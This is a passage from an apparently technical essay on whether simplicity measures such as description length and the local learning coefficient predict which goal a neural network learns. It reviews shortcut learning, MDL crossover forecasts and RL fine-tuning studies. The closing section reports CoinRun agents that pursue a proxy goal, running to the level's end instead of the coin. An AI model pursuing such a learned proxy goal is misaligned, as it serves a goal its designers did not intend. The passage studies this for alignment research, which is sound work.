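where $m$ is a whole number that also describes the geometry. The $\log n$ arises because the best tolerance is proportional to $1/n$. With more data, it becomes worthwhile to specify the weights more finely, and each tightening costs bits in proportion to $\lambda$. The theorem assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and note that the framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

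For a particular solution $w$ with average loss $\mathcal{L}(w)$, the leading terms of the total length are

$$n\mathcal{L}(w) + \lambda(w)\log n$$

This is the free-energy formula of singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the LLC comes from. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.30 nats and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 50. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 369 and 635, so a Bayesian learner favours the simpler solution. Beyond about 43,000 examples it favours the more accurate one. If the losses are equal, it always favours the solution with the lower LLC, by a factor of roughly $n$ for each unit of difference. The formula can therefore distinguish between solutions that mutual information ranks equally. For networks trained by gradient descent, this trade-off has so far been observed in certain experiments but lacks the theory that exists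 for Bayesian learning.

### The test on Pythia

To compare the LLC with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models to a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights and were saved at various points in training. They estimated the LLC separately, by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Over a wide range of training, the number of levels needed rose almost linearly with the LLC, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

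The fit is less impressive than that figure suggests. The theory predicts a straight line for bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of levels, but the plots show the number of levels itself. The fits also leave out some saved models. And both quantities rise during training, so each would correlate with anything else that grows steadily over the same period.

The estimated LLCs are also too small to fit the theoretical formula. They are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, which under the formula implies far less than a thousandth of a bit per weight. No rounding scheme could achieve that. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values, and they compare estimates only within the training of a single model. The experiment supports the claim that compressibility falls as the LLC rises,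 but not the formula that connects the two.

### Which language?

The main objection to description length is that it depends on the language of the description. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which limits the difference to the length of a translation program:

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad\text{for every object } x$$

Here $K_U$ and $K_V$ are the Kolmogorov complexities in two general-purpose languages, and the constant $c$ depends on the languages but not on $x$.

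The invariance theorem places almost no restriction on which of two particular goals has the shorter description. We can turn any language into a new one in which the single bit 0 means "go to the cheese" and every other program begins with an extra 1. Going to the cheese then has the shortest description, and every other description is only one bit longer than before. The new language is contrived, but the theorem still applies to it.

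More data usually outweighs the constant. If a worse rule needs an extra 0.05 bits per maze and the constant is 5,000 bits, then after more than 100,000 mazes the better rule gives the shorter total description in both languages. When two goals fit every training maze equally well, the difference per maze is zero, so no amount of training data will outweigh the constant.

Generalization bounds avoid this problem because any code fixed in advance gives a valid guarantee, and a poor choice only makes it looser. Predicting what a network will learn, however, requires the code that matches its inductive biases. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that practical codes require a "seemingly arbitrary prior", and constructs codes for transformers that are optimal in a limiting sense. That optimality holds only up to a constant, so it can't be used to predict which of two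 goals that fit the data equally well a network will learn.

It is better to let the network define the language. A prequential code does this through the learning curve. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses such a code to predict when a network will stop relying on a shortcut, and accepts that the code's length depends on the knowledge already in the learning algorithm. Researchers usually isolate the part of a prequential code that describes the model by subtracting the code length of the data under the final network. Qiu and colleagues point out that this is only a rough estimate, since nobody can decode a model from the difference.

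Parameter volume has another advantage over program length when two goals fit the training data equally well. A difference in program length stays constant as the number of training examples $n$ grows, while the effect of a difference in LLC grows with $\log n$. This advantage applies only to the local version of parameter volume, because the code in the theorem assigns one codeword to all weight settings that make the same predictions on the training distribution. A network that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese would therefore share a codeword.

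If the network defines the language, what counts as "simple" depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues found shorter descriptions for a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, than for a fully connected network of equal size. When they applied the same fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, the convolutional network became less compressible than the fully connected one. The shuffle removes no information, but it destroys the local patterns that the convolutional network can describe briefly. Similarly, if one goal has a shorter description than another in one architecture, the order may be reversed in a different architecture.

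A description can also be short because the language it is written in already contains the answer. Lotfi and colleagues lowered their CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% by first training a network on part of the data and then describing the final network relative to that one. Often the first network had already learned the task, so there was almost nothing left to describe, and the short description explains very little about generalization. Similarly, the weight changes in a fine-tuned language model may have a short description only because the original model supplies most of the behaviour. The description length of a goal in such a model therefore depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

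## Whether training favours simple functions, and simple in which sense

If the network determines which descriptions are short, a forecaster needs to know which functions the network favours. The usual answer is that training favours simple functions. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure, and researchers use the term with at least six different measures.

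| Measure | What counts as simple | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | A short program computes the function | The function |
| Frequency | The output changes slowly as the input changes | The function |
| Rank | A few strong patterns make up most of each weight matrix | The weights |
| Parameter norm | The squared weights have a small sum | The weights |
| Parameter volume | A large share of all weight settings compute the function | The function and the architecture |
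| Speed of learning | Training finds the function early | The function, the architecture and the training procedure |

There is some evidence that training favours simplicity by most of these measures. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, report that Rahaman and colleagues found networks learn low-frequency functions first, and that Kalimeris and colleagues could explain a network's predictions early in training with a linear classifier. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that the effective rank of the weight matrices generally fell during training in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. Networks that memorized random labels ended up with higher-rank middle layers than networks trained on the true labels.

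"Frequency" can also describe the input rather than the function. The low frequencies that Şirin and colleagues studied were coarse variations within an image, such as shading. A classifier can use only the lowest frequency in an image and still compute a high-frequency function. This would happen if its output depended only on the image's average brightness but changed at 50 different brightness levels.

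### Where the measures disagree

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) includes artificial features that divide a line into slabs with alternating labels. It measures simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the labels, which is one fewer than the number of slabs.

Suppose one such feature has 1,000 slabs of equal width and another has five slabs of irregular width. Beyond a fixed set of instructions, a program for the first needs only the number 1,000, which takes about 10 bits. A program for the second has to list four boundaries, which takes about 40 bits if each is given to one part in a thousand. The 1,000 slabs are therefore simpler by program length, but the five slabs are far simpler by number of linear pieces, at 4 against 999. Speed of learning matches the ranking by number of pieces. Gradient-based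 training learns features with five or seven slabs quickly, but earlier work showed that it fails on periodic functions like the 1,000-slab feature when the number of slabs is large.

Measures of simplicity based on weights can also disagree with measures based on functions. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change both the measured information and the parameter norm without changing the function. For example, if a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01.

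Different measures of simplicity also give conflicting results for trained networks. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a polynomial to a network's output along a straight line between two inputs. They count the network as simple if the polynomial needs only low powers, which gives it a low effective degree. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings. Networks with a higher effective degree had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, as a simplicity theory would predict. But networks with a larger parameter norm had a smaller gap, so using the norm to measure complexity would lead to the opposite conclusion, that more complex networks generalize better.

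### Functions from random weights

A bias towards simplicity could exist before any training. The parameter-function map matches each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined this map in a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 output bits describes each function, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions.

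They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to $1/(88.7\,r)$. By that formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

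Because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating patterns that occurred earlier in it. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure. The result matches a theoretical bound on the probability of a function $f$ with approximate complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. Probability also correlated with other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function. These measures were also correlated with one another but differed in which regularities they picked up, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which best captures the regularity of real data.

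The bound is an upper limit on a function's probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that every simple function is common. Most functions produced by random draws have probabilities fairly close to the limit, but the probability of a particular simple function can be far below it. Showing that a goal has a short description therefore doesn't show that a network is likely to learn it.

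### What happens when the bias is weakened

Even when probability correlates with simplicity, some other property of the network could be what makes it generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias towards simplicity in a ten-layer tanh network, using the same 128 inputs. Drawing a tanh network's initial weights from a wider distribution weakens its bias towards functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but doing so in a ReLU network makes hardly any difference.

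They trained the networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors and tested them on the other 64. Roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the network with the strong bias generalized well and the one with the weakened bias did significantly worse. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

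Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This was still too weak to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones. If the probability falls as $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, the functions with complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with complexity 20, even though each of them is far less likely than a simple one.

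Mingard and colleagues then treated the probability of each function under random weights as a Bayesian prior $P(f)$. After a training set $S$,

$$P(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S|f)$ is 1 if the function fits every training example and 0 otherwise. They multiplied an approximate version of this likelihood by the prior and obtained a forecast of how complex the trained networks' functions would be. It reproduced the main trends for three targets and several sizes of training set. That comes close to a prediction in advance, but it covers only the complexity of the learned function, and computing it required the correct answers on all 128 inputs.

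When two functions fit the training data equally well, only their priors distinguish them. If gradient descent samples functions in this way, the choice between them depends only on parameter volume.

### Whether the optimizer contributes

That last condition is disputed. Researchers can test it by removing the optimizer. In a procedure called guess and check, they repeatedly draw random weights and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. The method works only on small training sets, because a random function labels all 20 examples in a two-class set correctly about once in a million attempts.

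Chiang and colleagues trained networks with this and other gradient-free methods and, according to Lai and Jin, reached test accuracies comparable to those of stochastic gradient descent. They concluded that generalization doesn't depend on a bias in gradient descent. Peleg and Hein replied in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). According to the summary in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), they pointed to confounding factors in the earlier experiments and found that guess and check generalized worse than gradient descent. Making the networks wider improved generalization with gradient descent but not with guess and check, so the optimizer was contributing to generalization. Making them deeper worsened generalization with both methods.

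Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that experiments for and against the volume explanation may have conflicted because they used training sets of different sizes. For networks with two-valued weights, the researchers estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

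Whatever bias the optimizer adds probably doesn't come from batch noise. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that plain gradient descent generalizes nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent when it converges, so any important bias must already be present in the plain version. Mingard and colleagues don't claim that volume explains everything. They try to explain why large networks generalize at all, and they expect the optimizer to matter for the separate question of what makes one good network better than another.

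The dispute is about accuracy on fresh samples from the training distribution. Two goals that produce the same behaviour on that distribution have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Gradient descent and random sampling could therefore match perfectly on every test in this literature and still produce networks with different goals.

### Architectures and targets that do not suit the bias

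Teney and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift* (2024), attribute the bias to how a network's weights parametrize functions. They could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' results with a different loss function, but the results disappeared when they replaced the ordinary network with an "unbiased learner" architecture. Random weights that fit the training data generalize only if the architecture turns most random weights into simple functions. Lai and Jin's summary of the paper says that it traces the bias to components such as the ReLU activation function, and finds that networks favour functions of a particular complexity. The network's design sets this level, which is low for common architectures. The tanh experiments also support this, because drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution shifted the most common learned functions from simpler than the target to more complex than it.

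A simplicity bias also helps only if the target function is simple. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments, the error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target function. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner does better than any other, so a bias that improves results on some targets must worsen them on others. Networks do well on real data because much of it is highly structured, but that doesn't guarantee they will do well on any particular task.

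The bias toward simple functions can reduce accuracy even when a network could easily learn the right answer. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature, which a straight boundary separates with 95% accuracy, and many seven-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. When the simple feature was absent from the data, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100%. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty didn't stop the networks from relying on the simple feature when it was present.

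### Digits joined to vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also built a version of this test from real images, placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always showed the digit 0 with a car and the other always showed the digit 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The digits are much simpler by their measure, since a linear classifier gets 99.9% of them right but only 68.9% of the vehicles.

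They trained four standard image classifiers on 50,000 of these pairs. To see which half a network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Randomizing the digits reduced performance to chance, while randomizing the vehicles changed neither performance nor the networks' confidence. The vehicles could be learned, since one of the four classifiers reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. Combining several networks or training them on deliberately perturbed images didn't lead them to use the vehicles.

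One limitation is that the experimenters had to choose the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why such tests rely on partly artificial data. Joining two pictures fixes the boundary between the features in advance, but a view of a maze has no such boundary between the cheese and the corner.

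In 2026, Yunis reported networks that did use the vehicles. He trained small fully connected networks on the same kind of data in successive rounds:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way until it converges.
2. Take the three strongest input directions from each of its weight matrices.
3. Reset the weights and train again, removing those directions from the weights and from every update.
4. Add the strongest directions of the new network to the list and repeat.

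After the first round, the network used only the digits, as in 2020. Swapping zeros and ones in the test images raised the error rate to near 100%, while swapping cars and trucks had no effect. The two strongest patterns in its first layer were visibly digit detectors. In later rounds, the blocked directions covered more and more of what distinguishes the digits, and swapping the vehicles eventually produced error rates above 70%. Performance on ordinary validation images got worse because the networks had to use a harder signal.

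The two studies therefore agree about ordinary training. They differ in the training procedure, because the later rounds of the 2026 study blocked the simple feature. Yunis also tried changing only the optimizer, to Muon, which gives more weight to weaker directions, but the networks still ignored the vehicles. The blocking method did not carry over well to larger image classifiers. Groups of networks trained with it reached 30.4% accuracy on a new task, about the same as the 29.8% for groups trained from different random weights.

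A network can also ignore the vehicles in its output while retaining information about them. A simple classifier applied to the middle layers of networks from the early rounds could tell cars from trucks 65% of the time, compared with 69% for networks from the late rounds. Yunis cautions that this classifier was powerful enough to work out part of the distinction itself. Still, the small difference suggests that the bias affects what the output depends on more than what the layers contain.

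### An unseen choice between two goals

The claim that networks prefer simple functions supports some predictions about behaviour on new inputs. The overwhelming majority of functions that fit a training set give effectively random outputs elsewhere, and these experiments give good reason to expect that a trained network will not learn one of them. A mouse trained on mazes with the cheese in the corner will probably do something orderly when the cheese is moved. However, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are both orderly goals, and the experiments on random weights mostly compare orderly functions with disorderly ones.

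A second difficulty is that many functions can pursue the same goal. "Go to the corner" covers every function that takes the mouse to the corner, whatever route it follows and however it reacts to irrelevant details. Suppose that each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits, and that one function of 50 bits pursues the corner while 16 functions of 53 bits each pursue the cheese. The simplest function pursues the corner, with a relative probability of $2^{-50}$. But the functions that pursue the cheese have a combined relative probability of $16 \times 2^{-53} = 2^{-49}$, so the cheese is twice as likely. On this account, a goal's probability depends on the total volume of network weights that produce it. Nobody can estimate that volume for a large agent by drawing random weights, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did for networks with seven inputs.

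In the experiment with digits and vehicles, one feature was much simpler than the other by a measure fixed in advance, and four architectures gave the same result. A forecaster who finds a gap that large, measured for the same kind of network and training procedure, has reason to predict that the network will learn the simpler goal. If the gap is small, or if one goal has the shorter program but the other is learned faster, the claim that training favours simple functions gives no prediction until someone has shown which measure governs that kind of training.

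## Predicting when a network gives up a shortcut

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether description length predicts what a network learns. They asked how much training data a network needs before it switches from a shortcut to a more complicated but more accurate feature. Their theory predicts this amount for each task, and they compared the predictions with the behaviour of trained networks.

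### The crossover

Suppose a network behaves like an ideal MDL learner, choosing the model $p$ that gives the shortest total description of the model and the training labels. Part of the cost of the labels is pure chance, which no model can predict, so it is the same for every candidate and drops out. For $N$ training examples, the learner then minimizes

$$L(p) + N\,d(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the model cost in bits. The excess cost $d(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The model cost counts once, while the excess cost counts for every example, so a cheap but inaccurate model wins on small datasets and an expensive but accurate one wins on large ones. For a shortcut $s$ and an intended feature $t$, the totals are equal at

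$$N^* = \frac{L(t)-L(s)}{d(s)-d(t)}$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe in the model and leaves 0.30 excess bits per example, while the intended feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. The intended feature takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per example, so the crossover comes at 3,600 examples. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 400 bits for the shortcut and 1,050 for the intended feature. With 10,000, they are 3,100 and 1,500.

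The formula also implies how many counterexamples a network needs before it gives up the shortcut. Suppose the intended feature always predicts the label and takes 900 more bits to encode than the shortcut.

| Share of examples where the shortcut fails | Excess cost of the shortcut, bits per example | Crossover, examples | Counterexamples by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 3,100 | 157 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 11,100 | 111 |
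| 0.1% | 0.011 | 79,000 | 79 |
| None | 0 | never | none |

The required number of counterexamples changes much less than their share of the data. The number even falls as counterexamples get rarer, because a more reliable shortcut justifies more confident predictions, and each failure then takes more bits to encode. In the last row, the mouse's cheese is always in the corner, so the two goals differ only in the number of bits needed to describe the model.

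### Why more data can reduce robustness

Adding data favours the feature that best predicts the training labels, and that feature may not work elsewhere. Marty and colleagues consider training data from several environments, such as photographs from several places. A robust feature, one that predicts the label equally well in every environment, may still make some errors. A network could reduce those errors by identifying each example's environment and using the correlations that hold there. This takes a more complicated model, and it can fail in a new environment.

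Suppose that such an environment-dependent model takes 10,000 bits to describe and encodes the data with no excess bits. It takes 9,000 more bits to describe than the intended feature above but saves 0.05 bits per example, so its total code length is shorter beyond 180,000 examples. The ideal learner uses the shortcut up to 3,600 examples, the intended feature from there to 180,000, and the environment-dependent model after that. Marty and colleagues call the middle range a robustness window.

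There may be no amount of training data at which the learner uses the intended feature. At 3,600 examples, the shortcut and the intended feature both have a total description length of 1,180 bits. If the environment-dependent model had a shorter total description length at that point, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to that model.

Adding data from new environments can have the opposite effect to adding more from existing ones. If the shortcut fails in the new environments, relying on it adds more to the description length, and the learner stops using it sooner.

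### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested both crossovers with handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Each image came from one of two environments. In the first, digits labelled low were green and digits labelled high were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. Images could also carry a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment had its own set of watermarks, so a network that memorized them could use them to identify an image's environment.

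One experiment tested the switch from a shortcut to a robust feature by drawing three quarters of the images from one environment and leaving out the watermarks. Colour then predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. Encoding the labels using colour therefore took about 0.81 more bits per label than using shape.

The test of the switch away from a robust feature drew half its images from each environment, which made colour useless on its own. It also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time, with an excess code length of about 0.61 bits per label. The colours were assigned to match the labels after flipping, so a network could be right every time by memorizing 50 watermarks from each environment and combining the watermark with the colour.

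The harder step was to estimate the model costs. For each feature, they shuffled everything else in the data so that a network could learn only that feature. They then measured the feature's prequential code length, which adds up the losses on successive examples, and subtracted the final loss from each:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \ell_N)$$

In this formula, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\ell_N$ is the final loss, so the model cost is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Suppose the loss is 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 300 and 0.1 bits for the next 600, and then settles at 0.05 bits. The area is 95 + 135 + 30 = 260 bits. Marty and colleagues included partly trained networks among the candidates because a crude version of the digit's shape might become worth using before the full version does.

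Finally, they trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, on datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. They recorded a switch at the dataset size where shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

### How well the forecasts did

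In both experiments, the networks switched features at about the predicted dataset size. In the second, they relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate sizes and shifted to the watermarks at larger ones, so more data did make them less robust.

Marty and colleagues then varied the label noise, the reliability of the colour and the number of watermarks. Across these settings, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where the two numbers are equal, which matters because forecasts that were all ten times too high would correlate just as well. The method has no parameters fitted to the observed switches. This agreement is much stronger evidence than finding, after training, that the learned feature was simple by some measure.

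The paper contradicts itself on how complexity affects the timing of the switch. The caption of the watermark figure states that a more complex feature makes the switch come earlier, whereas the main text states that more watermarks should delay it. The formula supports the main text. If the environment-dependent model in the example took 19,000 bits instead of 10,000, the crossover would move from 180,000 examples to 360,000. Greater complexity makes the switch come earlier only when it belongs to the feature that the network is giving up. The caption is probably a mistake, because the published code confirms that these experiments varied the number of watermarks, the feature that the network was moving towards.

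### Compression or a learning-curve forecast?

The method counts a feature as simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. A critic could therefore restate the result without mentioning compression, as "networks start using a feature once they have enough data to learn it", which sounds close to circular.

The forecast isn't strictly circular, because Marty and colleagues measured the costs on isolated features and used them to predict what happens when features compete. That prediction could have failed if, for instance, a network that already got most labels right from colour had too little error left to drive it towards the digit's shape. The switch could then have come far beyond the predicted size.

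The harder question is what compression adds to the learning curves. Let $\ell(n)$ be the loss of a network trained on $n$ examples of an isolated feature, and assume that it has the same loss on the original data. If a candidate network stopped training after $t$ examples, its total cost on a dataset of $N$ is

$$\int_0^t [\ell(n)-\ell(t)]\,dn + N\ell(t)$$

The derivative with respect to $t$ is $(N-t)\,\ell'(t)$. Since the loss falls with more data, this is negative until $t = N$, so the best candidate is the network trained on all $N$ examples. Its total cost is simply the sum of the losses along the way:

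$$\int_0^N \ell(n)\,dn$$

The compression forecast is therefore that a network uses the feature with the lower cumulative loss up to $N$. A plain learning-curve forecast would compare only the losses at $N$.

The two rules can disagree by a wide margin. Suppose the loss for the shortcut stays at 1 bit for 143 examples and then drops to 0.30 bits, while the loss for the intended feature stays at 1 bit for 1,053 examples and then drops to 0.05 bits. These curves give the model costs used earlier, 100 and 1,000 bits. The intended feature has the lower current loss from example 1,053 onwards, but the lower cumulative loss only from example 3,600. Real curves fall more gradually, but the rules would usually still give different crossovers. Marty and colleagues report no comparison between the rules, though it would be the best test of whether compression contributes anything to the theory.

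Other evidence suggests that the learning curve matters more than the code length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area as a rough estimate of how much structure a network has learned. This estimate was typically several times larger than the length of an explicit code for the model, although the two correlated well on the datasets tested. If explicit codes for the digit and colour models were also, say, a third as long as the estimates, the predicted crossovers would come at a third of the dataset size and no longer match the observed ones.

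*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used prequential code length in a similar way. One of its artificial features was whether the first number in a sequence equals the last. A programmer can state that rule in one line, but its measured code length was about 398,000 bits for 200,000 examples, while a plain list of the labels would have taken only 200,000 bits. The code was long because networks trained on the early examples overfitted and then made confident mistakes. Prequential code length evidently measures how hard a feature is for a particular network to learn, which can be very different from the length of the shortest program.

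In their main experiments, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In each of 20 datasets, a grammar rule determined the label, and a surface cue, such as a singular noun before the verb, correlated with the label. They then added sentences that had the cue but broke the rule. When the rule was easier to extract relative to the cue, as measured by code length, the model tended to need a smaller share of these sentences before it followed the rule almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2. Trends were similar when they used a measure based on validation loss instead, so code length may not be essential to the result.

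### A measure that does not depend on learning speed

Measuring complexity without training a network is one way to avoid the charge of circularity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* for transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks. In one version, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, and the transformer predicts the next ball. It can memorize the $D$ urns and infer which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the contents of any urn from the draws so far. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns but fails on new ones.

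Wurgaft and colleagues wrote out both strategies as code and data, and measured their complexity $K$ with ordinary file-compression programs. Their formula for the point at which memorizing takes over is

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the difference between the two complexities after raising each to the power $\beta$, $\Delta L$ is the difference in loss, and $N$ counts training steps. This has the same structure as the crossover in the digit experiments, except that evidence builds up more slowly than in proportion to $N$. It also describes a loss of robustness with more training, since the strategy that works on new urns comes first.

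Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to some training conditions, and it also predicted the transformers' behaviour well in others. It correctly implied that the time before memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last two observed points departed from the predicted curve.

However, they had to fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' own predictions, and the best-fitting value of $\beta$ fell as the networks got wider. The file compressors measure each strategy's complexity, but the fitted $\beta$ determines how strongly a given network avoids complexity. Marty and colleagues need no fitted parameters because they measure complexity on the network itself. Neither method derives a network's preference from a definition of simplicity that is independent of the network.

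*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) offers an account of such transitions that doesn't use description length. It proposes that separate parts of a small network memorize and generalize, and that each learns more slowly as the other reduces the loss. In this account, their relative speeds determine which strategy the network ends up using. A switch between strategies is therefore weak evidence for a compression theory unless the theory also predicts the timing of the switch better than the alternatives do.

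### What a forecaster has to know

Marty and colleagues knew every useful feature in their images because they had put them there, as in the experiment with digits and vehicles. A forecaster who overlooks a feature with a shorter total description length than the listed candidates will predict the wrong one. For the mouse, the candidates might include the cheese, the corner, anything yellow and the end of the longest corridor.

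The theory also treats the candidates as alternatives, so its ideal learner drops one feature completely when it adopts the next. The trained networks, however, changed gradually and relied on both features around the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving each strategy a weight that shifts smoothly, with equal weights at $N^*$. A forecast for an agent near the crossover would have to allow for behaviour that mixes two goals.

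The number of examples doesn't determine the crossover on its own either, because extra data can slow training, as it did for the transformer that Paren studied. With a fixed number of steps, the transformer couldn't learn an 18-bit feature from 80,000 examples, but it learned it perfectly when he increased the steps in proportion to the data. Marty and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training each network until its progress stopped. If training stops earlier, a rule based only on $N$ can predict a switch that never happens.

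Marty and colleagues point out that pre-training also changes how many bits each feature takes to encode. If it reduced the intended feature in the first example from 1,000 bits to 200, the crossover would fall from 3,600 examples to 400. In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, some models followed the grammatical rule even when the cue had accompanied it in every training example, provided the rule was easier to extract. Pre-training could equally reduce the bits needed for a proxy, so forecasters have to measure these bit counts on the pre-trained model.

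### From labels to goals

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* studies a case between image classifiers, which learn which label to give, and agents, which learn what to do to earn reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning to continue film reviews. In one task, the model earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. During training, the word "review" appeared in every prompt with a high rating and in no others, so the model could rely on either the rating or the word.

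Across several such pairs of features, the models earned more reward on prompts where the two features disagreed when the intended feature had a short code length relative to the other one. This is direct evidence about features that coincide completely in training, where the crossover formula's prediction depends only on the model's code length. The researchers also added prompts that contained only the unintended feature to the training data. For one pair, these prompts had to make up 1% of the data before the model handled them well, compared with 50% for a pair with a much harder intended feature.

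The study used small models and one pair of features at a time, and it left out training runs that failed to reach a good policy. The models also learned only which of two kinds of text to write. A mouse in a maze makes a series of moves that determine what it sees next, so its training examples are not independent draws from a fixed set. Its training signal is reward instead of bits of label information, so any threshold for abandoning a proxy depends on how much reward the mouse loses by following it.

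The digit experiments come close to the third of the four grades set out earlier, a prediction made before the result. Marty and colleagues specified the candidates and the code, and they computed the crossover without using the behaviour they were predicting. However, they do not report recording the forecasts in advance, and the forecasts are about features in labelled images, not goals. The best evidence about goals in this line of work is the correlation found with GPT-2, which belongs to the second grade and covers only a simple choice between two behaviours.

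The fourth grade requires the same method to work in a new setting without adjustment. Marty and colleagues argue that their theory applies to any architecture, but they tested it on only one kind of small network and one family of images. The main obstacle to broader tests was the computation required, because every point on a learning curve requires training a new network from scratch. A large language model would have to be retrained many times for each candidate goal.

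## Complexity and reward in agents that learn the wrong goal

The standard example of an agent that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Only the coin earned points (10), and it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

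An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got it more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

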